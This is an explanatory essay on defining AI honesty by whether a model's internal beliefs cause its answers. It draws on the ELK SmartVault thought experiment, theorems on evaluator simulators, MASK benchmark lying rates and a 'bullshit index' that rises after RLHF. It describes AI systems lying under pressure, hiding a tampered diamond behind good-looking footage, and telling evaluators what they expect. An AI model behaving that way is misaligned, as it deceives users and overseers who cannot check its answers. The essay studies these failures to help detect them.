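# Honesty as causal dependence of an AI's answers on its internal beliefs

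## What does it mean to define honesty by what causes an answer?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, honesty is a relation between a system's answers and what it believes. It matters most when people ask an AI questions whose answers they cannot check themselves, such as whether a long program contains a subtle bug. The simplest definition, the matching definition, counts an answer as honest when it agrees with the system's belief. The more demanding dependence definition also requires that the belief caused the answer.

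### Truthfulness and honesty

Suppose the wind gauge at a weather station has jammed and always shows "no wind". A forecaster who doesn't know about the fault reads the gauge and announces a calm afternoon while a gale blows. The announcement is false but honest. A colleague who knows about the fault works out from the other instruments that the wind is probably strong, but announces a calm afternoon anyway. The colleague's announcement is dishonest, even if the wind happens to drop and it turns out to be true.

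*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it fits the facts, and honest if it gives the speaker's own best guess about them. Truthfulness can be too much to ask, since a system may not know the answer, but even a badly informed system can be honest, such as the paper's example of a weather-reporting AI with a jammed gauge. Truthfulness and honesty coincide for a system that is capable and well informed enough for its best guesses to always be right.

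Incompetence and dishonesty also need different remedies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines incompetence as stating a falsehood that the system assesses as true, and dishonesty as stating something the system believes to be false. Better sensors and more data help with incompetence, but they don't stop a system that has the right belief from answering with something else.

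### Reading and changing what a network represents

We can at least ask a human forecaster what they believed, but an AI's reply to that question is another output that may be dishonest, so researchers examine the model's internal states.

A language model is a neural network, a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. It takes in text as numbers and outputs a prediction of the next word. The numbers in between are the network's internal activity. Researchers call a pattern in that activity an internal representation if it stands for something, such as the city under discussion or the truth of a sentence. These patterns emerge in training rather than being written in by hand. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) collects examples of this. A network that learned to play chess came to represent a range of human chess concepts, and a network that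 learned only to predict the next piece of text in reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable.

Researchers usually read a representation with a probe, a simple classifier separate from the network. To build one for truth, a researcher feeds the network many statements known to be true or false, records the activity in a middle layer, and fits a rule that sorts the true from the false using only those recordings. If the rule also works on new statements, the activity carries information about truth, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information.

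To find out whether a representation affects the output, researchers intervene. They alter the network's internal activity directly, or replace it with activity recorded while the network processed a different text, and then let the computation continue. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from a Claude model. When someone asks for the capital of the state where Dallas lies, a representation of Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with the California one and left the question unchanged, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the intermediate representation helped cause the answer, which a probe could not have established.

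Here, a belief state is an internal state that represents how things are and guides a system's predictions and choices as well as its answers.

### The SmartVault

The standard thought experiment comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An imaginary AI guards a diamond by running the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owners cannot operate the machinery themselves, but they can watch the vault through a camera.

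The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. This works when the actions are simple, but when they are complicated the search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, so that the screen still shows a diamond on its pedestal after the real one is gone.

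The predictor, though, got the footage right. If the camera will show a diamond because someone will tamper with it, then the computation that predicts the picture must take the tampering into account, so the machine contains the information the owners need. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The owners train the reporter on easy cases, where they are confident of the right answer, and hope it will answer just as well on hard ones.

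Two quite different reporters would pass that training.

One is the direct translator, which puts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into the owners' terms. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while the owners think in terms of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond among those points and gives the owners' description of its location.

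The other is the evaluator simulator. An evaluator is the person or process that judges the AI's answers, here the owners. The evaluator simulator takes the predicted footage, works out what the evaluator would infer from watching it, and gives that conclusion as its answer. The Alignment Research Center calls it the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prefer "evaluation simulator" because the judge need not be human.

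On the easy cases the evaluator is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and score the same. They part company once the camera is fooled, as a table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sets out (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge). For the question whether the diamond is in the vault, it comes to this:

| In the vault | On camera | Direct translator | Evaluator simulator |
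|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, camera tampered with | Diamond | No | Yes |

The contrast is slightly older than the vault. Paul Christiano had drawn it in a run of blog posts earlier in 2021, where he set an AI that translates its own model of the world into language against one that predicts how a human would answer. One of the posts, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, gives the human side as a formula, and the formula makes plain why the evaluator simulator fails. An idealised human who has made the observations ω answers a question q with

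Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here s is a possible history of the world as the human conceives of it, P gives its probability, and O(s) is what the human would have observed in it. The human discards every s that does not fit the observations ω, reweighs the rest, and computes the answer from them. An evaluator simulator computes the same expression with the predicted footage in place of ω, so nothing else the predictor represents about the vault can affect the answer. Two futures that produce the same footage must therefore get the same answer, even if the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other.

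Training on the easy cases doesn't favor the direct translator. If anything, it favors the simulator, because the simulator copies mistakes in the owners' labels, and even one mistake makes it fit those labels better than the translator does. Christiano and colleagues then proposed a series of training strategies that might separate the two, and looked for a counterexample to each.

### The dependence definition

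Under the dependence definition, *an answer is honest when the system's own belief about the matter causes the answer in the right way.* The direct translator and the evaluator simulator therefore differ even on the easy cases, where their outputs are identical, because their answers come from different sources.

Research on introspection in language models has produced similar causal criteria. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a criterion called grounding, which requires the model's description of its state to depend causally on that state. The researchers tested for grounding by injecting a concept into the model's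 activity and checking whether the model's description of its own state changed to match.

Introspection is a narrower notion than honesty, however, because it concerns only what a system reports about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* also requires the system to represent its own state *as* a state, such as "a thought about love", rather than just have love-related activity that affects its words. Honesty about the diamond requires only that the answer come from the system's belief about the vault. A direct translator could be perfectly honest about the diamond without representing its own workings at all.

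### A relation and not a circuit

The dependence definition defines honesty as a relation between an AI's belief states and its answers, and many different mechanisms could satisfy it. It does not guarantee that a network has an honesty circuit, where a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Such a circuit would be convenient because researchers could look for it and then check that it is active.

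One reason is that a single model uses different mechanisms for different questions. The Claude model that Anthropic studied answered the question about Dallas in two geographical steps. For the sum 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and one that computed its last digit. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it selected the rhyme before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word, "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". An honest answer would therefore have to depend on a different mechanism for a question about a capital, a sum or the model's own next line.

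When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but the researchers had seen it use a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written. If so, the model's explanation did not come from the calculation that produced its answer, even though the same network produced both within moments. This would make it hard to find one part that makes the whole system honest.

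Retraining is another reason, because it can change which parts of a model produce its answers. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied one fairly small model, with three billion parameters. They looked for the circuit of attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that produced its answers to chemistry questions, trained it further on science questions, and looked again. After two passes through the training data, 59.0% of the original heads were still in the circuit if the model had learned by imitating correct answers, and 72.5% if it had gone on to learn from rewards. The new circuits reproduced the retrained models' behaviour on the task.

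The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the original circuit included just over half of the model's heads, and a random set of the same size would contain about half of that circuit. A figure of 59% could mean that much of the mechanism moved to other heads, or that the search selects somewhat different heads each time.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives a clearer example of a function spreading to new components. It studies how a model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Further training on this task strengthened the components that already performed it and produced new ones that did the same thing.

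*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several studies in which later training mostly reused a model's existing mechanisms. In one, training strengthened an existing circuit, and in another it acted as a thin wrapper around existing abilities. In a third, training bypassed an ability but left it in place. This last result is the worst for defining honesty by a circuit, because an inspector could find the circuit intact even though the answers no longer passed through it.

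Christiano and colleagues use an example to show that people can care about a mechanism without being able to describe it. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". Alice's explanation is that Bob knows the capital of France and is inclined to answer honestly. This explanation corresponds to the usual mechanism by which Bob's brain recalls and reports facts, although neither of them has any idea how that mechanism works. Now suppose that someone has replaced that part of Bob's brain with a tiny machine, which computes the answer and drives his neurons so that he says "Paris". His answer is still correct, but it would be plainly wrong to say that he gave it because he learned it in school.

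The example was originally meant to settle what an AI should tell people about Bob, but it applies equally well to the AI's own answers. Alice explains Bob's answer by saying that he recalls a fact and reports it, without specifying how his brain does this. His neurons could do it in many ways, and the way could change over time, and he would still be answering from what he knows. Her explanation doesn't fit the tiny machine, because Bob's knowledge no longer causes the answer.

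### What the definition leaves open

Most of the difficulty is in specifying what it means for an answer to depend on a belief "in the right way". The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state only as a random seed, to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Changing the belief state may well change this reporter's answer, but the answer does not report the belief, so dependence alone is not enough for honesty.

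The definition also has to specify how an honest answer may depend on the evaluator. The evaluator simulator goes wrong by using an evaluator model, an internal representation of what the evaluator knows, thinks or will approve. But a system that explains a diagnosis to a child in simple words also uses a representation of its listener, and nobody would call the explanation dishonest for that.

The definition also assumes that the model has a belief for its answer to depend on. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study that uses probes to catch models stating what they believe to be false, acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives informal criteria for knowledge but no formal definition. The *Singapore Consensus* treats honesty as operationally undefined when researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses as true,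 and a definition based on belief has the same problem.

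## Why is it not enough that answers match beliefs?

The matching definition is much easier to apply than the dependence definition, because a tester only needs to find out what the model believes and compare it with what the model said, without tracing how it arrived at its answer. The definition also works well for ordinary lies. If a salesman thinks a car's brakes are worn and tells the buyer they are fine, we can call him a liar without knowing how his brain produced the statement.

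### Measuring the match from outside

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned this definition into a test with 1,500 examples. They published 1,000 and held back 500 to check whether developers were tuning their models to the public ones. Each example concerns a proposition that the researchers know to be true or false, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a task that a false claim would serve, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers avoided prompts that announce "new evidence", because those might change the model's belief instead of pressuring the model to contradict it.

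The model answers the pressure prompt once. In separate, neutral conversations, the researchers ask it about the same proposition three times, adding two related questions for yes-or-no propositions. If all these answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, B. Another language model reads the pressured response and extracts what it asserts about the proposition, S. If S and B differ, the model has lied. If the pressured response dodges the question, or the neutral answers disagree, the example counts as neither honest nor a lie. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases.

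Four of the models they tested show the range of results:

| Model | Lied | Honest | Neither | Belief correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the largest share of honest answers of any model in the study, but that share was under half. The benchmark's headline honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie. The tiny Llama model in the last row has the best score, 86.9%, although it gave the fewest honest answers. It seems that a model this small seldom had a consistent belief to contradict.

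Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Part of the negative correlation arises because small models lack beliefs that their answers could contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples in which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative.

Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72%, Claude Sonnet 4 in its "thinking" mode scores 95%, and the top entry scores 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's later results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this improvement may be due to the prompts, whose writers targeted older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prompts that led those models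 to lie may not have the same effect on newer ones.

Changes in grading also make the scores hard to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports lying rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, on a modified version of the test that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. A forum post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes 71.9% from the card of the company's earlier Grok Code Fast 1. Not every new model improves on the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

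MASK can catch a model contradicting itself, but it only compares answers with other answers. Suppose a model responds to every question, neutral or pressured, by predicting what a well-informed judge would accept as true. It will give the same answer both times and count as honest. Ren and colleagues deliberately chose facts that people can verify, so the judge would nearly always be right, and this model, an evaluator simulator, would look just like a direct translator.

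In 27% of the private set, the test does not measure the model's belief. The instructions in these examples give the model the relevant facts and then encourage it to tell the user something else. The researchers assume that the model believes those facts and ask no neutral questions to check.

As a further check, the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had told the truth, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is decent evidence that the test picks out real contradictions, though these replies are also answers that may not depend on the model's beliefs. So although a high lying rate counts against a model, we can't tell from a low rate what causes its answers.

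### The weather reporter as a diagram

A stricter version of the matching definition needs an account of belief that does not rely on other answers. Friedl and colleagues provide one using causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions, and diamonds for the score that training is meant to raise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent has that variable's value when it decides.

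The main example is the weather-reporting AI. It receives a question, Q, and a report with three measurements, M₁, M₂ and M₃, for temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and it chooses an answer, D. The report doesn't include the sunshine, Y. Sunshine affects the measurements, so there are arrows from Y to M₁, M₂ and M₃. The AI can use the measurements to guess whether the sun was shining, but there is no arrow from Y to D because the AI never observes the sunshine directly.

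The score, U, is 1 if the AI gives the correct value of a measurement and 0 otherwise. There is no arrow from Y to U either. The developers see the same reports as the AI and have no record of the sunshine, so they cannot reward a correct answer about it. Friedl and colleagues call variables like this latent. For eliciting knowledge from an AI, it matters whether a variable is latent for the people asking. The AI might see the variable, or might just be better than they are at inferring it.

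The diagram can also represent changes in conditions. If temperatures at the station average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, moving the system to a hotter country might change these figures to 20°C and 4°C. This is an intervention on M₁, which replaces one probability distribution with another and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best available answers under all possible interventions, of which training covers only a few. For example, if a robustly capable agent learns that the wind gauge has jammed, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other instruments.

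Two such diagrams are needed to define honesty. One describes the world as it is, and the other describes the world as the agent takes it to be, with the agent's own probabilities. Definition 6 of the paper uses the second. If o is everything the agent observes when it answers, then the answer "Y = y" is honest exactly when

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ,

where Pr_A is the agent's own probability. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2 is honest if it answers "sunshine" and dishonest if it answers anything else.

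This is a matching definition because it compares the answer with the belief and doesn't mention how the agent produced the answer. It is still demanding, since an agent counts as honest only if all its answers match its beliefs under every possible intervention, so a few lucky matches are not enough.

Definition 6 is less strict about confidence. It allows an agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.34 and the two alternatives 0.33 each to predict sunshine without qualification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Definition 6 would count these answers as honest if each was the model's best guess. Friedl and colleagues note that a question can also ask for the agent's degree of confidence, and that honesty would then need a different definition.

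### When a reward for truth is a reward for honesty

Developers usually cannot see an AI's beliefs, so they cannot reward it for reporting them. They can sometimes check whether an answer is true, and Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which rewarding true answers is just as good.

An honest agent can say something false in two ways, which the paper illustrates with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, but this time they are wrong, and he has no way of knowing. Another referee's linesmen are always right, so he has all the information he needs, but he has a bad model of where it comes from. He is convinced that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call.

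Theorem 4.1 rules out both. Suppose the agent is sufficiently capable and its observations always settle the answer, so that one value has probability 1 in the true diagram. Then its best guess is always correct, and the honest answers are exactly the true ones.

The proof measures capability by regret, δ, the expected score that the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent with low regret under all the interventions must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. Its probabilities can be wrong only by an amount proportional to δ. Since the right answer has a true probability of 1, the agent must give it a probability of at least

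1 − Cδ,

where C is a constant that depends on the diagram. Once δ is small enough for Cδ to fall below ½, the right answer has more than half of the agent's probability, and no other answer can be its best guess.

Defining honesty as a match between answers and beliefs suggests a way to train an honest AI without looking inside it, by making it capable, giving it enough information and rewarding it for true answers. The AI can be uncertain about some answers, because an agent trying to earn the reward should then give its best guess, but someone has to know which answers are true to reward them.

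### What a fallible evaluator rewards

Friedl and colleagues therefore add the evaluator to the diagram as a separate variable, E. The evaluator decides what the answer should have been, and the agent scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

The paper's example is an AI that predicts whether pieces of code are correct and is scored against an engineer's labels. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one subtle type of bug. When the AI comes across such a bug, it thinks that the code is probably broken but that the engineer will probably label it "correct", so it scores the point by answering "correct". The paper calls this a learnable mistake, which means that, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. If the engineer instead ticks the wrong box one time in ten at random, the most probable label is still the right one, and the AI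 does best by telling the truth.

According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluator simulator. This is because such an agent gets the best possible score, which requires agreeing with the evaluator's predictable mistakes, and it is capable enough to know they are mistakes.

The theorem concerns an ideal agent that gets every available point. A real system that never noticed the engineer's blind spot could go on reporting its best guesses. The label "dishonest" is also strict, since it applies even if the agent tells the engineer what he expects on only one type of question. Still, the result undermines the plan above, because greater capability makes the agent better at spotting where a false answer would score higher, as well as making its beliefs more accurate.

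Training only on questions that the evaluator gets right cannot guarantee honesty, as Theorem 5.2 shows. An agent that aims at the truth and one that aims at the evaluator's answer get the same score whenever the evaluator is right, as with the two reporters in the SmartVault. If the evaluator is wrong in some situation outside training, the second agent will give the same wrong answer there. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are equally capable in training may produce this agent instead of the honest one.

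### How much the assumptions carry

The theorem depends heavily on the paper's definition of "indifferent", which is that, for all the developers know, training may output either agent. Once we grant this, the conclusion follows almost immediately. If a simulator gets full marks, and training might produce anything that gets full marks, then training might produce a simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it would still be true if only one in a million training runs produced a simulator.

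Real training may well favour one network over another even when both give identical answers to every training question, because one is simpler or easier for the training process to reach. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, as covering any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. That isn't quite the same condition, because a method that uses only behaviour could still happen to favour honest networks. The theorem establishes that the training score cannot be the reason it favours them. To have grounds for expecting honesty, developers need to know of some other bias in the process that favours it, or use training methods that examine the model's internals.

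The other big assumption is that the agent and the developers share the same variables. "Sunshine" has to be in the agent's model of the world as well as theirs, and each question has to refer unambiguously to its variable. This excludes ontology mismatch, where the AI's internal concepts don't match the questioner's. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. They also assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes. A reporter with a jammed gauge may be wrong about the wind, but it has to be right that the gauge shows "no wind".

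Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 inherit further restrictions from earlier work by Richens and Everitt. They hold for almost all diagrams with a single decision and a single score, and only if the agent's decision affects nothing in the world except that score. The last condition fits a weather reporter, whose forecast does not affect the weather, better than a traffic reporter, whose report that a road is clear will lead drivers to fill it.

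These assumptions weaken the optimistic result more than the pessimistic one. If the AI has concepts that its developers lack, Theorem 4.1 no longer guarantees that rewarding truth will reward honesty. Theorem 5.2 does not need the restrictions on decisions and scores. It shows only that something can go wrong, and a simplified world is enough to show this because any method guaranteed to work on the harder, realistic problem would also have to work in the simple case.

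### An evaluator who is never wrong

In both theorems, the simulator fails by giving an answer that differs from its belief, which the matching definition forbids. The theorems therefore show only that it is difficult to train a system to meet the definition. To find a fault in the definition itself, we need a simulator whose answers always match its beliefs.

Suppose the weather service has an evaluator whose logbook always records the sunshine correctly, both in training and afterwards. A reporter trained on this evaluator's feedback has learned to predict the logbook. When asked whether the sun was shining, the reporter predicts the logbook's entry and gives that as its answer.

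Friedl and colleagues observe, in a note to their definition of learnable mistakes, that an infallible evaluator cannot make any. With such an evaluator, the probability that the logbook entry will be "sunny" always equals the probability that it was sunny. If the reporter understands this, its best guess about the entry always matches its best guess about whether it was sunny, so it is honest under Definition 6 whatever the weather.

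Yet the reporter is answering a different question from the one it was asked. If we intervened on its internal states to change its prediction of the logbook but not its belief about the sun, its answer would change to match the new prediction, whereas a direct translator's answer would stay the same. The reporter's belief about the sun may still influence its answer indirectly, by helping it predict the logbook, and the formal conditions on dependence must specify whether that could ever be enough. The matching definition doesn't address this, because it requires only that the belief and the answer agree.

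A defender of the matching definition can reply that if a system's answers match its beliefs in every possible situation, people have no reason to care how it arrives at them, because nobody who asks it a question will ever hear something it disbelieves.

As far as the infallible evaluator goes, I think we have to grant the point: nobody is worse off.

 

The reply is even stronger if "every possible situation" includes those in which somebody tampers with the logbook. In the framework of Friedl and colleagues, an intervention may alter any variable, including the evaluator's verdict. Under that intervention the simulator repeats the false entry, so its answer no longer matches its belief and it fails the matching definition after all. But a defender who argues this way has nearly adopted the dependence definition, since the test now depends on what the answer would be if the verdict changed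 and the sunshine did not.

The larger problem is that nobody can observe every possible situation. Developers see a finite number of answers and want to know whether to trust the next one. Say that a reporter has answered 10,000 questions correctly, all of them on matters the evaluator got right. A direct translator would have given those answers, and so would an evaluator simulator. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two after the test:

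P(translator | answers) / P(simulator | answers) = [P(answers | translator) / P(answers | simulator)] × [P(translator) / P(simulator)].

Both hypotheses predict the answers equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the test leaves the odds unchanged. If the odds started out even, the chance of an honest answer on the next question that the evaluator would get wrong is still one half, no matter how many more questions of the same kind are added to the test.

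Testers can do better by choosing questions on which the evaluator is wrong but they know the truth. They could stage a theft from the SmartVault and fool the camera. A system that simulates someone watching the screen would fail this test, so the test is well worth running, but a system that simulates the testers would pass, because they know about the staged theft. Theorem 5.2 then applies again with the testers as the evaluator, as long as they too would be wrong in some situation.

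To predict whether a system's answers will match its beliefs on questions that no available evaluator can check, we need both the record of past matches and some view about what produced them. We have reason to expect the match to continue when the evaluator fails if the system's beliefs produced its answers, but to break if a model of the evaluator produced them.

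## Which kind of dependence on belief is required?

On the loosest reading, dependence requires only correlation, meaning that the AI's answers and beliefs vary together across many questions. A tester with some estimate of the AI's beliefs can measure this without intervening on the system.

### Correlation

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, score language models with a correlation of this sort. For each statement they record the model's belief, p, which is the probability it gives to the statement, and its claim, y, which is 1 if the model presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. Their Bullshit Index is

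BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it calls true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it calls false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it calls true. The quantity r is the correlation coefficient for the case where one variable takes only two values. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they hardly follow them.

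In the main experiment, a shopper in a virtual shop sees the prices of three products and asks an AI assistant about a feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant has a table of features, which sometimes has gaps. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here rewarded the models for satisfying the shopper. They estimated a model's belief from the probability of the first token, or piece of text, in its reply to a multiple-choice question. The index rose from 0.379 before RLHF to 0.665 after it, so the correlation fell from about 0.62 to about 0.34 in absolute value.

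In a controlled version with 3,600 scenarios, the researchers varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the table left the feature blank, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped reporting what it believed about the products, rather than become confused about them. That conclusion relies on the multiple-choice replies, which are also answers, though there was no shopper to please when the model gave them.

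### The liar and the bullshitter

The index uses the absolute value of r, so a system that always asserts the opposite of what it believes (r = −1) has an index of 0, the same as a perfectly honest system (r = 1). Liang and colleagues point this out and use the sign of r to separate the two. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as indifference to the truth, and the index is meant to measure that rather than lying.

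*On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) takes its main example from Fania Pascal, who told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted, because she had no idea how a run-over dog feels. Pascal did feel bad, so she wasn't lying, but she hadn't tried to get the description right. A liar has to keep track of what he takes to be true so that he can lead his listener away from it. A bullshitter relies on neither a belief that his statement is true nor a belief that it is false, and the statement may well be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, whose fault is "not what it is like, but how it was made".

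A formal account of honesty can easily leave out the bullshitter. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) presents a logical model of lying and acknowledges that the model cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a statement nor its negation. The model therefore cannot describe someone who makes the statement anyway.

Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter looks at the facts when they affect whether he will get away with what he says. A politician who only wants to please an audience of doctors will say many true things about medicine, because doctors would notice the false ones. His statements will correlate with the truth and with his own beliefs, even though he would have said something else to a more gullible audience.

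### Four code reviewers

Suppose an AI reviews code for an engineer. Its belief, B, is 1 if it thinks the code has a bug and 0 if it thinks the code is sound, and the two are equally likely. Its evaluator model, E, is 1 if the AI expects the engineer to think there is a bug and 0 if not. E copies B with probability 0.8, so the AI expects the engineer to agree with it four times in five. Its answer, A, is 1 if it reports a bug and 0 if it reports that the code is sound.

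The translator reports its belief, the simulator reports what it expects the engineer to think, the liar reports the opposite of its belief, and the fourth reviewer always reports that the code is sound. Three quantities describe how A is related to B:

- The correlation is P(A = 1 and B = 1) − P(A = 1)P(B = 1), divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is 0.5 if the variable is 1 half the time.
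- The total effect is the probability of A = 1 when someone sets B to 1 by intervention, minus the probability when someone sets B to 0, with everything downstream of B free to respond.
- The direct effect is the same difference with E held fixed.

| Reviewer | Correlation of A with B | Total effect of B on A | Direct effect, E held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator, A = B | (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
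| Simulator, A = E | (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | E − E = 0 |
| Liar, A = 1 − B | (0 − 0.25) / 0.25 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Constant, A = 0 | Undefined, as A never varies | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The Bullshit Index doesn't distinguish a careless but honest system from one that never reports its own belief. The simulator's index is 0.4, close to the 0.379 that Liang and colleagues measured before RLHF. A careless translator that misreports its belief at random one time in five has the same index, because its correlation is also 0.6. But the direct effect of belief on the answer averages 0.6 for the translator and is 0 for the simulator.

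A correlation also changes with the mix of questions. If the AI believes only 5% of the code has bugs, the simulator's correlation drops to 0.31 and its index rises to 0.69, even though the simulator works exactly as before. The mix affects Liang and colleagues' figure of 0.987 for GPT-4o, because they kept only scenarios that contained bad news about the product, so the model's beliefs could vary little. It doesn't explain the rise after RLHF, which they measured on a different set of scenarios that stayed the same before and after training.

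Worse, the belief and the answer can be perfectly correlated even when the belief has no effect on the answer. Suppose that some pieces of code contain a programmer's note, "fix this". The note causes the AI to believe that there is a bug, and separately causes it to say "there is a bug". If nothing else affects the belief or the answer, their correlation is 1. But if someone removes the belief and leaves the note in place, the AI still reports a bug. The belief's total effect on the answer is 0, so the definition has to require an effect and not just a correlation.

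### Direct effects

A total effect is not enough either. The simulator's belief B affects its prediction E of the engineer's view, and E determines its answer. If E copies B with probability k, the total effect is k − (1 − k) = 2k − 1. For an engineer who nearly always agrees with the AI (k = 0.99), it is 0.98. For the weather reporter that predicts an infallible logbook, k is 1, so the correlation and the total effect are both 1, as they are for the translator. But the direct effect of the reporter's belief is still 0. Influence that reaches the answer only through the evaluator model therefore doesn't make the answer honest, however strong it is.

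The distinction between total and direct effects comes from the study of causation in medicine and social science. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) illustrates it with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents some clots by preventing pregnancy, which causes them, so its total effect depends on how likely the women who take it would be to become pregnant without it. The direct effect depends on the pill and the body, so it carries over to other populations. Similarly, the simulator's total effect depends on how often the engineer agrees with it, so a change of engineer could bring that effect to zero, while the translator's would stay at 1.

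Pearl's example from the law shows why people may care about one causal path and not another. A court asked whether an employer would have made the same decision if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". The court was not asking about differences in hiring that arise from applicants' qualifications, even if race affected those qualifications.

The direct effect can depend on the value at which E is held fixed. For example, a cautious reviewer might report a bug only if it believes there is one and expects the engineer to think so too. With E fixed at 1, changing the reviewer's belief changes its answer, so the direct effect is 1. With E fixed at 0, the reviewer never reports a bug, so the direct effect is 0. Pearl calls these controlled direct effects because the experimenter chooses the value of E.

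Pearl's natural direct effect leaves E at the value it would have had without the change in belief. If the cautious reviewer starts out believing the code is sound, E is 1 with probability 0.2, so making it believe there is a bug has a natural direct effect of 0.2. If it starts out believing there is a bug, E is 1 with probability 0.8, and removing that belief has an effect of −0.8. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he receives a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, because he takes no aspirin without it, but it has a controlled direct effect if a doctor gives him aspirin whether or not he receives the drug.

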